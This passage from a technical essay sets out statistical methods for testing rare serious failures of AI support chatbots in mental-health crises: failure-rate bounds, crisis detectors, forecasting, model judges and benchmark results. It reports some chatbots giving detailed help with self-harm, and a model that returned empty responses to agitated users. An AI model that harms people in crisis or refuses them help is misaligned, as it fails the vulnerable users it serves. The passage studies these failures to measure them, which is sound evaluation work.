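A smaller λ makes selection stronger. As α approaches 1, the weight approaches e^(r/λ), an optimistic rule that strongly favours the top scores. At α = 2, the weight is 1 + r/λ, a pessimistic rule that favours them only mildly. With λ = 0.1, a reply that scores 1 is 148 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.5 under the optimistic rule, compared with 2.9 times at α = 1.5 and 1.8 times at α = 2.

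To set α, Hsu and colleagues use κ, their estimate of how densely the scores crowd near the maximum:

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is a typical value, such as the median over prompts. When many replies score close to the maximum, insisting on the very highest gains little, so caution is cheap. When high scores are rare, a cautious rule would often miss them.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with N up to 1,024. Plain best-of-N often improved accuracy at first and then reduced it, while the purely pessimistic rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than the pessimistic rule and avoided the decline seen with plain best-of-N. Hsu and colleagues describe the formula for α as a heuristic, and warn that the estimate can be wrong when scores form several separate clusters.

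However, the method uses only the scores, and tests by Gui and colleagues showed that these do not always reveal where the metric is wrong. Pessimism can also be dangerous if the reward model is what keeps harmful replies from users. Suppose the model correctly scores a dangerous reply 0 and safe replies 0.9. With λ = 0.1, the optimistic rule gives the dangerous reply about 1/8,100 of a safe reply's weight, while the pessimistic rule gives it a tenth. The pessimistic rule would therefore let through about 800 times as many dangerous replies.

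### Clipping the metric

Clipping replaces every score beyond a limit with the limit itself. The clipped score has no heavy tail, so the easy gains of Theorem 1 are no longer available. In the worked power-law example with equal numbers of good and bad candidates, clipping scores at 2 would tie all candidates above 2. Even an unlimited search would then pick among them at random and find a good one 85% of the time, compared with 50% without clipping. With the limit at 11, it would find a good one only 56% of the time, so the operator needs to know roughly where the metric stops being informative.

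The limit has to apply to each individual score. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping the average reward while keeping a KL penalty makes matters worse. Once the average is close to its cap, a model gains most by reducing its divergence, and rare, extreme scores let it keep a high average with the least divergence.

Clipping is harmful when the extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent, which has no reason to take account of huge gains or losses if its rewards are clipped. A support chatbot has the same problem with losses if the operator adds the 50,000-unit loss for each serious failure to the metric, then clips that loss because such large penalties make training unstable.

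| Largest penalty allowed | Version A | Version B | Version chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (no clipping) | 0.50 | −0.95 | A |
| 5,000 | 0.95 | 0.85 | A |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.01 | B |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 1.0496 | B |

Clipping the metric at any limit below about 1,700 units reverses the choice, and at a limit of 10 the failures have almost no effect on the comparison. Averages of the clipped metric would also vary much less between samples, which could give the operator false confidence.

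High scores and penalties should therefore be treated differently. Capping high scores loses little information, because an ordinary support conversation cannot do an enormous amount of good. But if penalties are capped, the metric no longer shows how much worse a catastrophe is than an ordinary failure, which is the information that matters most.

### A separate ceiling on serious failures

An operator can include serious failures in a weighted average, as above, where the weight is the number of units of benefit subtracted for each failure. Alternatively, the operator can set a ceiling on the rate of serious failures and choose the best version that stays under it. We can compare the two approaches by adding a more cautious version, C, which brings 0.8 units of ordinary benefit and fails in 0.2 conversations per 100,000.

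| Weight | Version A | Version B | Version C | Version chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.80 | B |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.78 | A |
| 50,000 | 0.50 | −0.95 | 0.70 | C |

The choice changes at weights of about 1,700 and 25,000. People who disagree about how bad a serious failure is could easily choose weights on different sides of these values.

Setting a ceiling requires the same judgement. A ceiling of 5 failures per 100,000 selects B, 2 selects A, 0.5 selects C, and 0.1 rules out all three. A ceiling of 2 leads to the same choice here as a weight between 1,700 and 25,000.

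The two approaches can lead to different choices when a version appears to offer much more ordinary benefit. Suppose version D brings 3 units of benefit per conversation and fails in 4 conversations per 100,000. At a weight of 50,000, its net value is 3 − 2 = 1, which is higher than C's 0.7. A ceiling of 0.5 rules D out, which loses 0.3 units per conversation if all the figures are right. But if a failure really does 100,000 units of harm, D's net value is −1 and C's is 0.6.

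The benefit figure may also be wrong, and if so it is probably too high, because the operator chose D for its high score. If D's true benefit is 1.05, the same as version B's, its worth at a weight of 50,000 is −0.95. In a weighted average, an inflated benefit can outweigh real failures. A ceiling on the failure rate prevents this, which is a strong reason to use one when the benefit comes from an optimised metric and the failure rate from a separate test.

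A ceiling on the failure rate has weaknesses too. If the ceiling is 0.5 failures per 100,000 conversations, a version with a rate of 0.1 counts the same as one with a rate of 0.49, so an operator who keeps optimising the ratings may drift towards the ceiling. Continuing to penalise failures below the ceiling reduces this drift. The ceiling also ignores how severe the failures are, which matters a great deal if harm has a heavy tail.

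Finally, the test for the ceiling is itself a metric. If developers train the chatbot against the same failure detector they use to check the ceiling, they will tend to select versions whose failures the detector misses. They should keep the test out of the optimisation, and run it on enough conversations to tell a rate below the ceiling from one above it.

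## Estimating how often rare failures occur and what they cost

A test with no failures is often the only evidence that a version stays under the limit on serious failures, and it is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What a clean test proves

If a chatbot fails in a fraction p of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. For small p,

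(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided that n is above 30.

After 1,000 crisis conversations without a serious failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* estimates that about 1.2 million people a week show suicidal tendencies in conversations with ChatGPT. If each of them had one such conversation and 0.3% of these went badly, 3,600 people a week would receive a response that could contribute to grave harm. The true number could also be zero, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

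The bound rises if the test does find failures. It is 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 10.5/n after five.

Repeating scenarios provides weaker evidence than testing new ones. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 scenarios 20 times each, and whether the chatbot fails depends almost entirely on the scenario. The test then has effectively 50 independent trials instead of 1,000, so observing no failures only puts an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate.

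A clean test record is also weaker evidence of safety if the developer used it to choose which version to release. If a developer tests 20 versions on 1,000 crisis conversations each, and every version has a true failure rate of 0.3%, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have no failures in testing, even though it is no safer than the others.

### Telling two versions apart

Version A from the opening example fails seriously in 1 conversation per 100,000, and version B in 4. If we test each version on 50,000 conversations, we should expect 0.5 failures from A and 2 from B. The chance that B shows no failures is e^(−2), or 13.5%, and the chance that it shows no more failures than A is 27%. Even if B showed none, we could only bound its rate at 6 per 100,000, which is above its true rate of 4.

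To find out how many conversations are enough, an evaluator can again ask for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the 5% significance level, which requires an expected difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations. Counts of rare failures vary in such a way that the square root of the count has a standard deviation of about 1/2, whatever the expected count. The difference between two such square roots has a standard deviation of √(1/2), so we need

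√(n p_B) − √(n p_A) = 2.80 × √(1/2).

Solving for n gives

n = 2.80² / (2(√p_B − √p_A)²) = 7.84 / (2 × 0.00001) = 392,000.

The evaluator therefore needs roughly 390,000 conversations with each version, which should produce about 4 failures from A and 16 from B. A common alternative formula, based on the difference between the two rates, gives 436,000. Exact tests, which are safer with so few failures, also need somewhat more than 390,000.

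Nearly all of those conversations are uninformative about serious failures, which can happen only when someone is in crisis. If 1 conversation in 1,000 involves a crisis, then A fails in 1% of crises and B in 4%, and the same formula requires only about 390 crisis conversations for each version. This is a strong reason to test crises directly, but the smaller sample is enough only if the chatbot fails about as often in test crises as in real ones.

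### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users are in both groups. It also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

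OpenAI also tested an updated version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated evaluation found that 91% of the responses showed the desired behaviour, compared with 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% is a failure rate for difficult conversations, so it may not be reliable to multiply it by 1.2 million people and conclude that 108,000 people a week receive a bad response.

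OpenAI warns that the error rates from these conversations do not represent ordinary traffic, because it chose conversations that were highly likely to produce undesired responses. In its documentation for a later model, GPT-5.1, OpenAI describes its test conversations as closer to a "worst case". They are typically very long, and their earlier turns already contain undesired behaviour from past models.

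The real error rate depends on what share of real crises are this hard, which OpenAI's announcement does not include. Suppose the chatbot responds badly in 9% of hard crises and 0.1% of the others. If 5% of crises are hard, about 6,500 of the 1.2 million people receive a bad response. If half are hard, about 55,000 do.

Not every undesired response is a serious failure. For example, a reply that leaves out a helpline might fall short of OpenAI's guidelines without making anything worse. Clinicians who rated the responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so it is also uncertain which responses count as undesired. On the other hand, a person in crisis may receive dozens of replies. If each reply had an independent 0.5% chance of being bad, someone who received 40 of them would have an 18% chance of getting at least one bad reply.

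OpenAI estimates that undesired responses about self-harm and suicide fell by 65% in real traffic, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. A fall from 1% to 0.35% would leave 4,200 of the 1.2 million people with a bad response, while a fall from 0.01% to 0.0035% would leave 42.

Test scores also depend on which hard cases are chosen. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that scores in a category called self-harm intent rose from 87% for the August 2025 version to 93% for the October version. Errors in that category fell by about half, compared with about 60% on the test where scores rose from 77% to 91%.

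More recent publications have updated the number of users but not the share in crisis. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February. That August, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the figure of 0.15%, which implies more than 1.35 million people a week at the newer user count.

OpenAI reports that its voice model GPT-Live-1 scored 0.96 on self-harm prompts, while its predecessor scored 0.89. But OpenAI built this test around cases where older voice models gave less than ideal responses. Some of those responses probably fell short by chance, so a new model that was no better overall would still tend to score higher on the same prompts.

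### Detecting a rare crisis

To count or respond to crises among hundreds of millions of users, a company needs automatic detection. A detector's sensitivity is the share of people in crisis that it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else that it does not flag. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, and 0.15% of a million users are in crisis.

| | In crisis | Not in crisis |
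|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 |

Of the 11,410 people flagged, 1,425 (about one in eight) are in crisis. The detector wrongly flags only 1% of the people who are not in crisis, but they outnumber those who are by 666 to 1. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would make 59% of the flags correct. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

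Predicting suicide itself is harder, because deaths are much rarer than expressions of intent. If 15 people in 100,000 died by suicide over the period in question, only 1 in 71 people flagged by a predictor with the same sensitivity and specificity would be among them. Few predictions about a person's future are likely to have such high sensitivity and specificity.

False alarms also distort estimates of how common crises are. The detector in the table flags 1.14% of users, over seven times the true share in crisis. An evaluator who knows the error rates can correct for this:

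true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, this gives (1.141% − 1%)/0.94 = 0.15%, the correct rate. But if the false-alarm rate is really 1.1% and the evaluator still assumes 1%, the estimate rises to 0.26%. This is why, as OpenAI says, small differences in measurement can significantly affect its figures.

The problem is worse when the detector looks for serious failures. Suppose an evaluator uses a detector with the same accuracy to compare versions A and B by counting flags. It would flag 1.0009% of A's conversations and 1.0038% of B's. Telling these apart with 80% power would take about 195 million conversations for each version, 500 times as many as with a perfect detector. Unless someone checks the flagged conversations by hand, the false alarms will hide the difference.

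Human review is also useful before a company acts on a flag. ChatGPT lets adult users name a trusted contact whom OpenAI can notify about a serious safety concern, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* says trained people review every notification before it goes out. With 800 million weekly users, the detector in the table would produce about 9 million flags a week. A company that could not review that many would have to make the detector flag less often, and would miss more people in crisis.

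Missed cases are hard to count, because nobody looks at conversations that were never flagged. One way to find them is to stage them. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. No parent account received an alert. If the alerts were active on 12 independent accounts, the 95% upper bound on the share of such accounts that produce an alert is 22%. (The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/12), is better than 3/n for so few trials.)

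OpenAI disputes the result, saying that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, so much of the testing may have finished too early, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the test, replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced timely alerts. The 22% bound applies only to accounts with active alerts, and there may have been fewer than 12 of them.

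### Forecasting from small tests

A test with no failures contains more information than the 3/n rule uses. A chatbot's replies to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that produced a safe reply in the test might produce a dangerous one later. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's probability of leading to a failure, then use the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast how risky the worst prompts will be in a much larger sample.

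Jones and colleagues compute the score −ln(−ln p) for each prompt, where p is the prompt's failure probability, so a higher score means a higher probability of failure. They plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores should lie close to a straight line, so they fit a line to the ten highest and extend it. This assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the logarithm of the largest failure probability by the same constant.

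Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts fails once in a million attempts and the riskiest of 1,000 fails once in 10,000. These failure rates are 10^(−6) and 10^(−4), so the tenfold increase in prompts multiplied the exponent by 2/3. If each further tenfold increase does the same, we get the following forecasts.

| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
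| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A test with one reply to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have been clean.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and their base models. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to −ln p over all the prompts, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time. The log-normal fit depends mostly on ordinary prompts, so it predicts the extremes poorly, as an overall correlation does.

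The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes little compute but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies repeatedly and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts remained accurate, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would fail more than half the time.

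They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once. This can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. With 100,000 prompts that each fail once in 100,000 attempts, the chance is 63%.

The method assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in real use. For a support chatbot, an evaluator could approximate this by sampling past conversations, with the users' permission. But the users may change after release, for example when the service reaches teenagers or people who write in another language. A sample of 1,000 conversations will also probably contain no example of a kind of crisis that occurs once in 10,000, in which case the ten highest scores won't reveal the danger, even if that crisis is especially likely to cause a failure.

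### Making failures common enough to count

Measuring small failure probabilities by repeated sampling is slow. If a prompt leads to a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, 500 attempts have only a 5% chance of producing at least one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead sample replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for the difference between the two models.

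They make the unsafe version by activation steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards harmful replies. They then draw k replies from it and calculate

(1/k) × Σ h(x) × T(x)/U(x),

where h(x) is 1 if an automatic judge considers reply x harmful and 0 otherwise, T(x) is the probability of x under the model they are testing, and U(x) is its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful replies half the time, and each of these is 5,000 times less likely under the tested model. Of 500 replies, about 250 are harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimate is 250/5,000/500, or 1 in 10,000. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

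The real ratios vary from reply to reply, and the estimate is noisy if a few are very large. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the unsafe version close to the original model, for instance by letting it write only the opening of a reply before the original takes over. Their estimates matched brute-force ones while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

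They also found that testing each prompt once can rank models wrongly. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, none disguised to get around safety training. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when they produced only their most likely answer. With 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%, although Qwen's share had been higher than Llama's with fewer samples.

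Wording mattered even more. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective at drawing out a harmful reply. For one request to Llama, the estimated chance of such a reply went from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. An evaluator who tests a single wording of each crisis could therefore misjudge the risk by several orders of magnitude.

An outside evaluator of a commercial support chatbot can rarely use this method, because it requires access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues also tested it only on single prompts and replies, whereas a crisis usually develops over many turns. They suggest extending it to whole conversations by simulating the user, but this would mean multiplying the probability ratios of all the turns, which is likely to make the estimates noisier.

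The judge can also be wrong. If it labels 1 safe reply in 100 as harmful, the estimate cannot fall much below 1%, however many samples the evaluator draws. Measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires a judge that makes this mistake far less often than once in 10,000 replies.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the riskiest unseen prompts, with good results. But they used 30% of a set of rewritten requests to predict the other 70%, which is much easier than forecasting from 1,000 conversations to millions.

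### From failure rates to losses

To decide whether a failure rate is acceptable, an operator has to know how much harm the failures do. The simplest measure is the expected loss, which is the failure rate multiplied by the average harm per failure. As before, the expected loss is 0.5 units per conversation for version A and 2 for version B.

If a failure does 50,000 units of harm and a conversation brings 1 unit of ordinary benefit, the break-even failure rate is 1/50,000, or 2 per 100,000. By the 3/n rule, an operator would need 150,000 conversations without a failure to show that the rate is below this. Version A's true rate is below break-even, but it would have only a 22% chance of passing this test. A longer test that allows some failures is fairer. With 970,000 conversations and at most 12 failures, A would pass about 82% of the time, while a chatbot at the break-even rate would pass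 only 5% of the time.

The expected number of failures differs from the chance of at least one, and the two are nearly equal only when both are small. Angell and colleagues treat them as equal in an example with a million queries a day and a failure probability of one in a million per query. The expected number there is 1 a day, but the chance of at least one failure is 63%. For a large service, that chance is close to 100% for both version A and version B, so it can't help the operator choose between them.

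Expected loss can be misleading when the harm per failure has a heavy tail. If the chance that a failure does more than x units of harm falls like x^(−1.2), the worst 1% of failures account for 46% of all the harm. A sample of 20 failures has an 82% chance of including none of them, so the average harm in such a sample will usually be much lower than the true average.

Information about harm can also arrive late. NPR describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. Her parents learned about the conversations only months after her death, when a friend asked to see her laptop. Even with a full transcript, it is hard to judge how much difference the chatbot's replies made.

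Very different patterns of harm can also have the same expected loss. A version that makes half its users lose 1 unit each has the same expected loss as version A, which makes 1 user in 100,000 lose 50,000 units. An operator who cares more about rare, large losses can look at the average loss among, say, the worst 1% of conversations, known in finance as expected shortfall or conditional value at risk. Counting only losses from serious failures, the averages for versions A and B are as follows.

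| Share of conversations | Mean loss, version A | Mean loss, version B |
|---|---|---|
| All (the expected loss) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Worst 1% | 50 | 200 |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

In the version that does 1 unit of harm to every second user, the mean of the worst 1% is only 1, so the measure separates it from version A. But in the last row of the table, every conversation in the worst share is a serious failure for both versions, so B looks no worse than A although it fails four times as often. The share therefore has to be larger than the failure rates the operator wants to compare. It also has to be large enough for the size of the test, because the worst 1 in 1,000 of a 1,000-conversation test is a single conversation. And since the measure ignores everything outside the worst share, an operator who minimised it could accept a large amount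 of ordinary harm.

Expected loss and the mean over the worst 1% can both miss failures that arrive together if the operator calculates them one conversation at a time. For example, two services might each handle a million conversations a week. One has about 10 serious failures every week, at random. The other usually has none, but in 1 week out of 100 a faulty update causes 1,000. Both average 10 failures a week, so their expected losses are equal, and so are their means over the worst 1% of conversations. Over the worst 1% of weeks, however, the first service averages about 19 failures and the second 1,000. Few operators will have the hundreds of weeks of data needed to measure this, so they have to ask which single faults could affect many users at once and how quickly they would notice.

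## Testing how a support chatbot handles a crisis

An operator can't wait for real crises to find out how a new version handles them, so the usual test is to write or simulate conversations with people in crisis and score the chatbot's replies. Several groups have published such tests since 2025, but their results are hard to compare because the groups chose different cases, conversation lengths and scoring rules.

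### Choosing the cases

General health benchmarks contain almost no questions about crises. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) classified 18,707 consumer health questions from six public benchmarks. Only 73 mentioned suicidal ideation and 36 self-harm, together less than 0.7%, and most of these were posts from medical forums. The newest group of benchmarks, which includes simulated conversations with an AI system, supplied only 9 of the questions on suicidal ideation and 5 of those on self-harm. A chatbot that failed every crisis question would lose about 0.6 percentage points from its average score. A perfect record on the 14 newest questions would still leave an upper bound of 19% on its failure rate. Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that these benchmarks provide no evidence of whether chatbots handle crises well or badly.

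Clinicians can write the cases for a dedicated test. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) describes 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote everything the user says. The conversations cover 23 kinds of crisis, with 20 to 41 for each kind, and range from vague hints to explicit plans.

Evaluators can also collect messages that already exist. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) drew 2,046 messages at random from 12 public data sets, some of them synthetic. They sorted the messages into six kinds of crisis and a "no crisis" group. Random sampling left some groups very small. Only 19 messages were about risk-taking, compared with 380 about suicidal ideation. Experts disagreed about many of these isolated messages. When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another labelled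 it no crisis about half the time.

A third source is harm that has already happened. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) started from 18 reported cases in which conversations with a chatbot contributed to a severe outcome, such as a suicide or a psychotic episode. They had GPT-5 write five variations of each case for each of 24 demographic groups, which gave 2,160 scenarios. These scenarios test for known failures but don't show how often such situations arise.

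The test should include messages from people who do not say outright that they are in crisis. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that all five of their models had trouble with indirect messages. When one user mentioned having drafted a farewell letter and asked what else to do "before I'm gone", GPT-4o mini replied with a checklist for leaving a job. The company Mpathic tested leading chatbots with 300 role plays designed by clinicians. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly.

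The test should also include ordinary conversations, because a chatbot that treats every sad remark as an emergency serves people badly too. About 60% of the messages in *Between Help and Harm* involved no crisis. But ordinary conversations need a separate score, because good results on easy cases can hide failures on difficult ones.

### How long the conversations should be

Testing how a chatbot behaves as a conversation develops requires more than one message. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a method in which a language model plays a vulnerable user for up to 10 turns, each consisting of one message and its reply. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky plan, which gave 30 profiles.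 The study ran each profile three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations.

An automated judge rated each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). The ratings rose as the conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user was manic or psychotic. In some conversations they rose gradually, in others they jumped early and stayed high, and in others they rose and then fell. The simulated user was told to try to make the chatbot fail and could adapt its approach, so some of the rise may reflect growing pressure on the chatbot. People in crisis do not usually try to make a chatbot fail, although some will press it repeatedly for the same thing.

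Rein and colleagues also found lower scores in longer conversations, 68.5% compared with 74.2% for single messages. They don't attribute the gap to length, because the longer cases may have been harder. Nearly all of the longer conversations had only three user messages. The clinicians wrote these messages in advance, so the user could not react to what the chatbot said.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran much longer conversations, averaging 18 turns. They tested each scenario on four models, producing 8,640 conversations and 157,054 turns. An automated judge classified 37% of the replies it assessed as making further harm more likely. This figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the scenarios were based on known disasters and the users' messages followed clinical models of how a condition gets worse. The judge also read each reply without the conversation before it, so it could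 easily misjudge a reply that depended on something said earlier.

Some failures appear only over weeks or months. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from chatbot histories that 22 people had donated for research. They varied each user's tone and knowledge of health, and ran 14,256 simulations, each with 60 sessions with an assistant that could remember earlier sessions. In most simulations, the user had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal ideation, self-harm or anxiety. The rest had no crisis and served as a comparison.

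After a crisis, the assistant's advice matched the user's readiness less well than in the comparison runs, mainly because it recommended steps too early, most often when the user's recovery had stalled. Plainly unproductive advice was rare, but the assistant often left out support that clinicians would expect, such as following up or planning next steps. A test that scores replies one at a time could miss both problems, because a recommendation to see a therapist looks equally sensible in week one and week ten. The study tested only one assistant, Gemma 4, so other chatbots may do better or worse.

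### Who scores the replies

Clinicians can't read tens of thousands of conversations, so most of these tests use language models as judges and compare their judgements with clinicians' on a sample. Rein and colleagues had three models vote on each item in a list of criteria. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The panel's average kappa with individual clinicians was 0.73, compared with 0.64 between clinicians. The team chose this panel as the best of 455, which would tend to inflate its score, but its kappa was still 0.73 on cases that weren't used to choose it.

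The other tests found weaker agreement. In SIM-VAIL, the correlation between the judge and a clinician was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians. In *Between Help and Harm*, the judge's score was within one point of a human expert's on a five-point scale 84% of the time, compared with 95% for two experts. If clinicians differ about what a good reply is, a judge that agrees with them as well as they agree with one another may still not be very accurate.

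Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well a judge detects serious failures, because they are so rare. Suppose clinicians find 10 serious failures among 1,000 replies, and a judge catches 4 of them and wrongly flags 4 safe replies. It agrees with the clinicians on 99% of the replies despite missing 6 of the 10 failures. Kappa is more sensitive to these errors, at 0.44, but doesn't separate missed failures from false alarms. An evaluator should therefore also run the judge on a set of replies that clinicians have already identified as serious failures. Weilnhammer and colleagues did something similar with selected high-risk and low-risk conversations, and their judge distinguished the two almost perfectly, though subtle failures would be a harder test.

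A judge may also favour models from its own developer. SIM-VAIL used Claude models both to play the user and to judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 1.02. With OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles, Sonnet's score worsened to 1.9. This was still better than the next-best chatbot's 3.02, though that figure came from the original set-up.

### Averages and worst cases

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had five models reply to each message three times and scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). An evaluator then has to summarise the scores.

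| Model | Average score | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, suicidal ideation | Harmful replies, self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 4.94 | 0.26% | 0.35% | 1.20% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.92 | 0.51% | 0.96% | 1.92% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 4.75 | 2.79% | 6.40% | 17.51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.72 | 0.80% | 2.19% | 4.80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.55 | 0.47% | 1.14% | 2.88% |

Grok 4 Fast had a higher average score than GPT-4o mini but gave six times as many harmful replies. GPT-4o mini often answered with a stock expression of regret and a suggestion to seek help, which earned a middling score. Grok 4 Fast usually did better, but sometimes gave a brief warning followed by detailed help with the harmful act. About 85% of its harmful replies were to messages about suicidal ideation or self-harm, though these made up only a quarter of the test messages.

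The contrast is sharper without the "no crisis" messages. Grok 4 Fast then has a higher average score than GPT-4o mini (4.44 against 3.93) but also a higher rate of harmful replies (6.4% against 1.0%). The judge differs from a human by more than a point in 16% of cases, so it can't reliably separate 0.47% from 0.51%, but it is unlikely to have produced a gap as large as the one between 17.5% and 2.9% by chance.

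Two models can have the same average score but very different numbers of serious failures. Suppose each answers 1,000 people in crisis, and a score of 1 is a serious failure.

| | Replies scoring 5 | Replies scoring 4 | Replies scoring 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 500 | 500 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Model F | 560 | 420 | 20 | 4.5 |

Model F's 20 serious failures lower its total score by 60 points compared with replies scoring 4, and 60 extra replies scoring 5 instead of 4 offset the loss. In the average, one serious failure therefore counts the same as three good replies that lack a finishing touch, such as a local phone number. With 61 extra replies scoring 5, Model F would have the higher average.

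The evaluator should therefore report the number of serious failures separately, with its upper bound. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues argue for this because a single failure in a crisis can be catastrophic. Reporting which kind of crisis the chatbot handles worst also helps, since an operator might be able to add a safeguard for that kind alone.

Worst-case results depend on how many replies the evaluator tests. If each reply has a 1% chance of failing seriously, a test of 3 replies will include at least one serious failure about 3% of the time, and a test of 50 will include one about 40% of the time. Two models' worst-case results are comparable only if the evaluator tests the same number of replies from each.

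A category can have the highest failure rate by chance. Suppose a model fails in 2% of cases in each of six categories, and the test has 50 cases per category. There is a 39% chance that at least one category will show a failure rate of 6% or more. In *Between Help and Harm*, Grok 4 Fast's rate of 14% for risk-taking comes from 8 harmful replies to 19 different messages. A high failure rate in a small category is a good reason to test more cases of that kind before drawing a conclusion.

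### What counts as a pass

A pass rule needs both a limit on serious failures and a minimum standard of help. With only the limit, a chatbot that refused to talk to anyone in distress would pass. Rein and colleagues found a mild version of this problem in one model, which returned no response in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34% in conversations where the user was growing agitated, but under 1% in conversations about planning a suicide. A test that checked only for harmful content would count every empty response as safe.

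The operator could set the limit using the earlier rule of at most 12 serious failures in 970,000 conversations. If 1 conversation in 1,000 involves a crisis, the test needs only about 970 crisis conversations, provided they are independent and about as difficult as real ones. The operator should fix the rule before the test and cap the number of attempts, since each one is another chance to pass by luck.

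October Health's *mental health concern recognition* reports the company's own test of its companion app, which included a separate rule against harm. The app passed all 100 cases, with an average score of 7.99 out of 8, but this proves little about how often it would fail in practice. If the cases were independent, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. The cases were also synthetic, and the judge was a model from the same GPT-5.6 family as the one under test.

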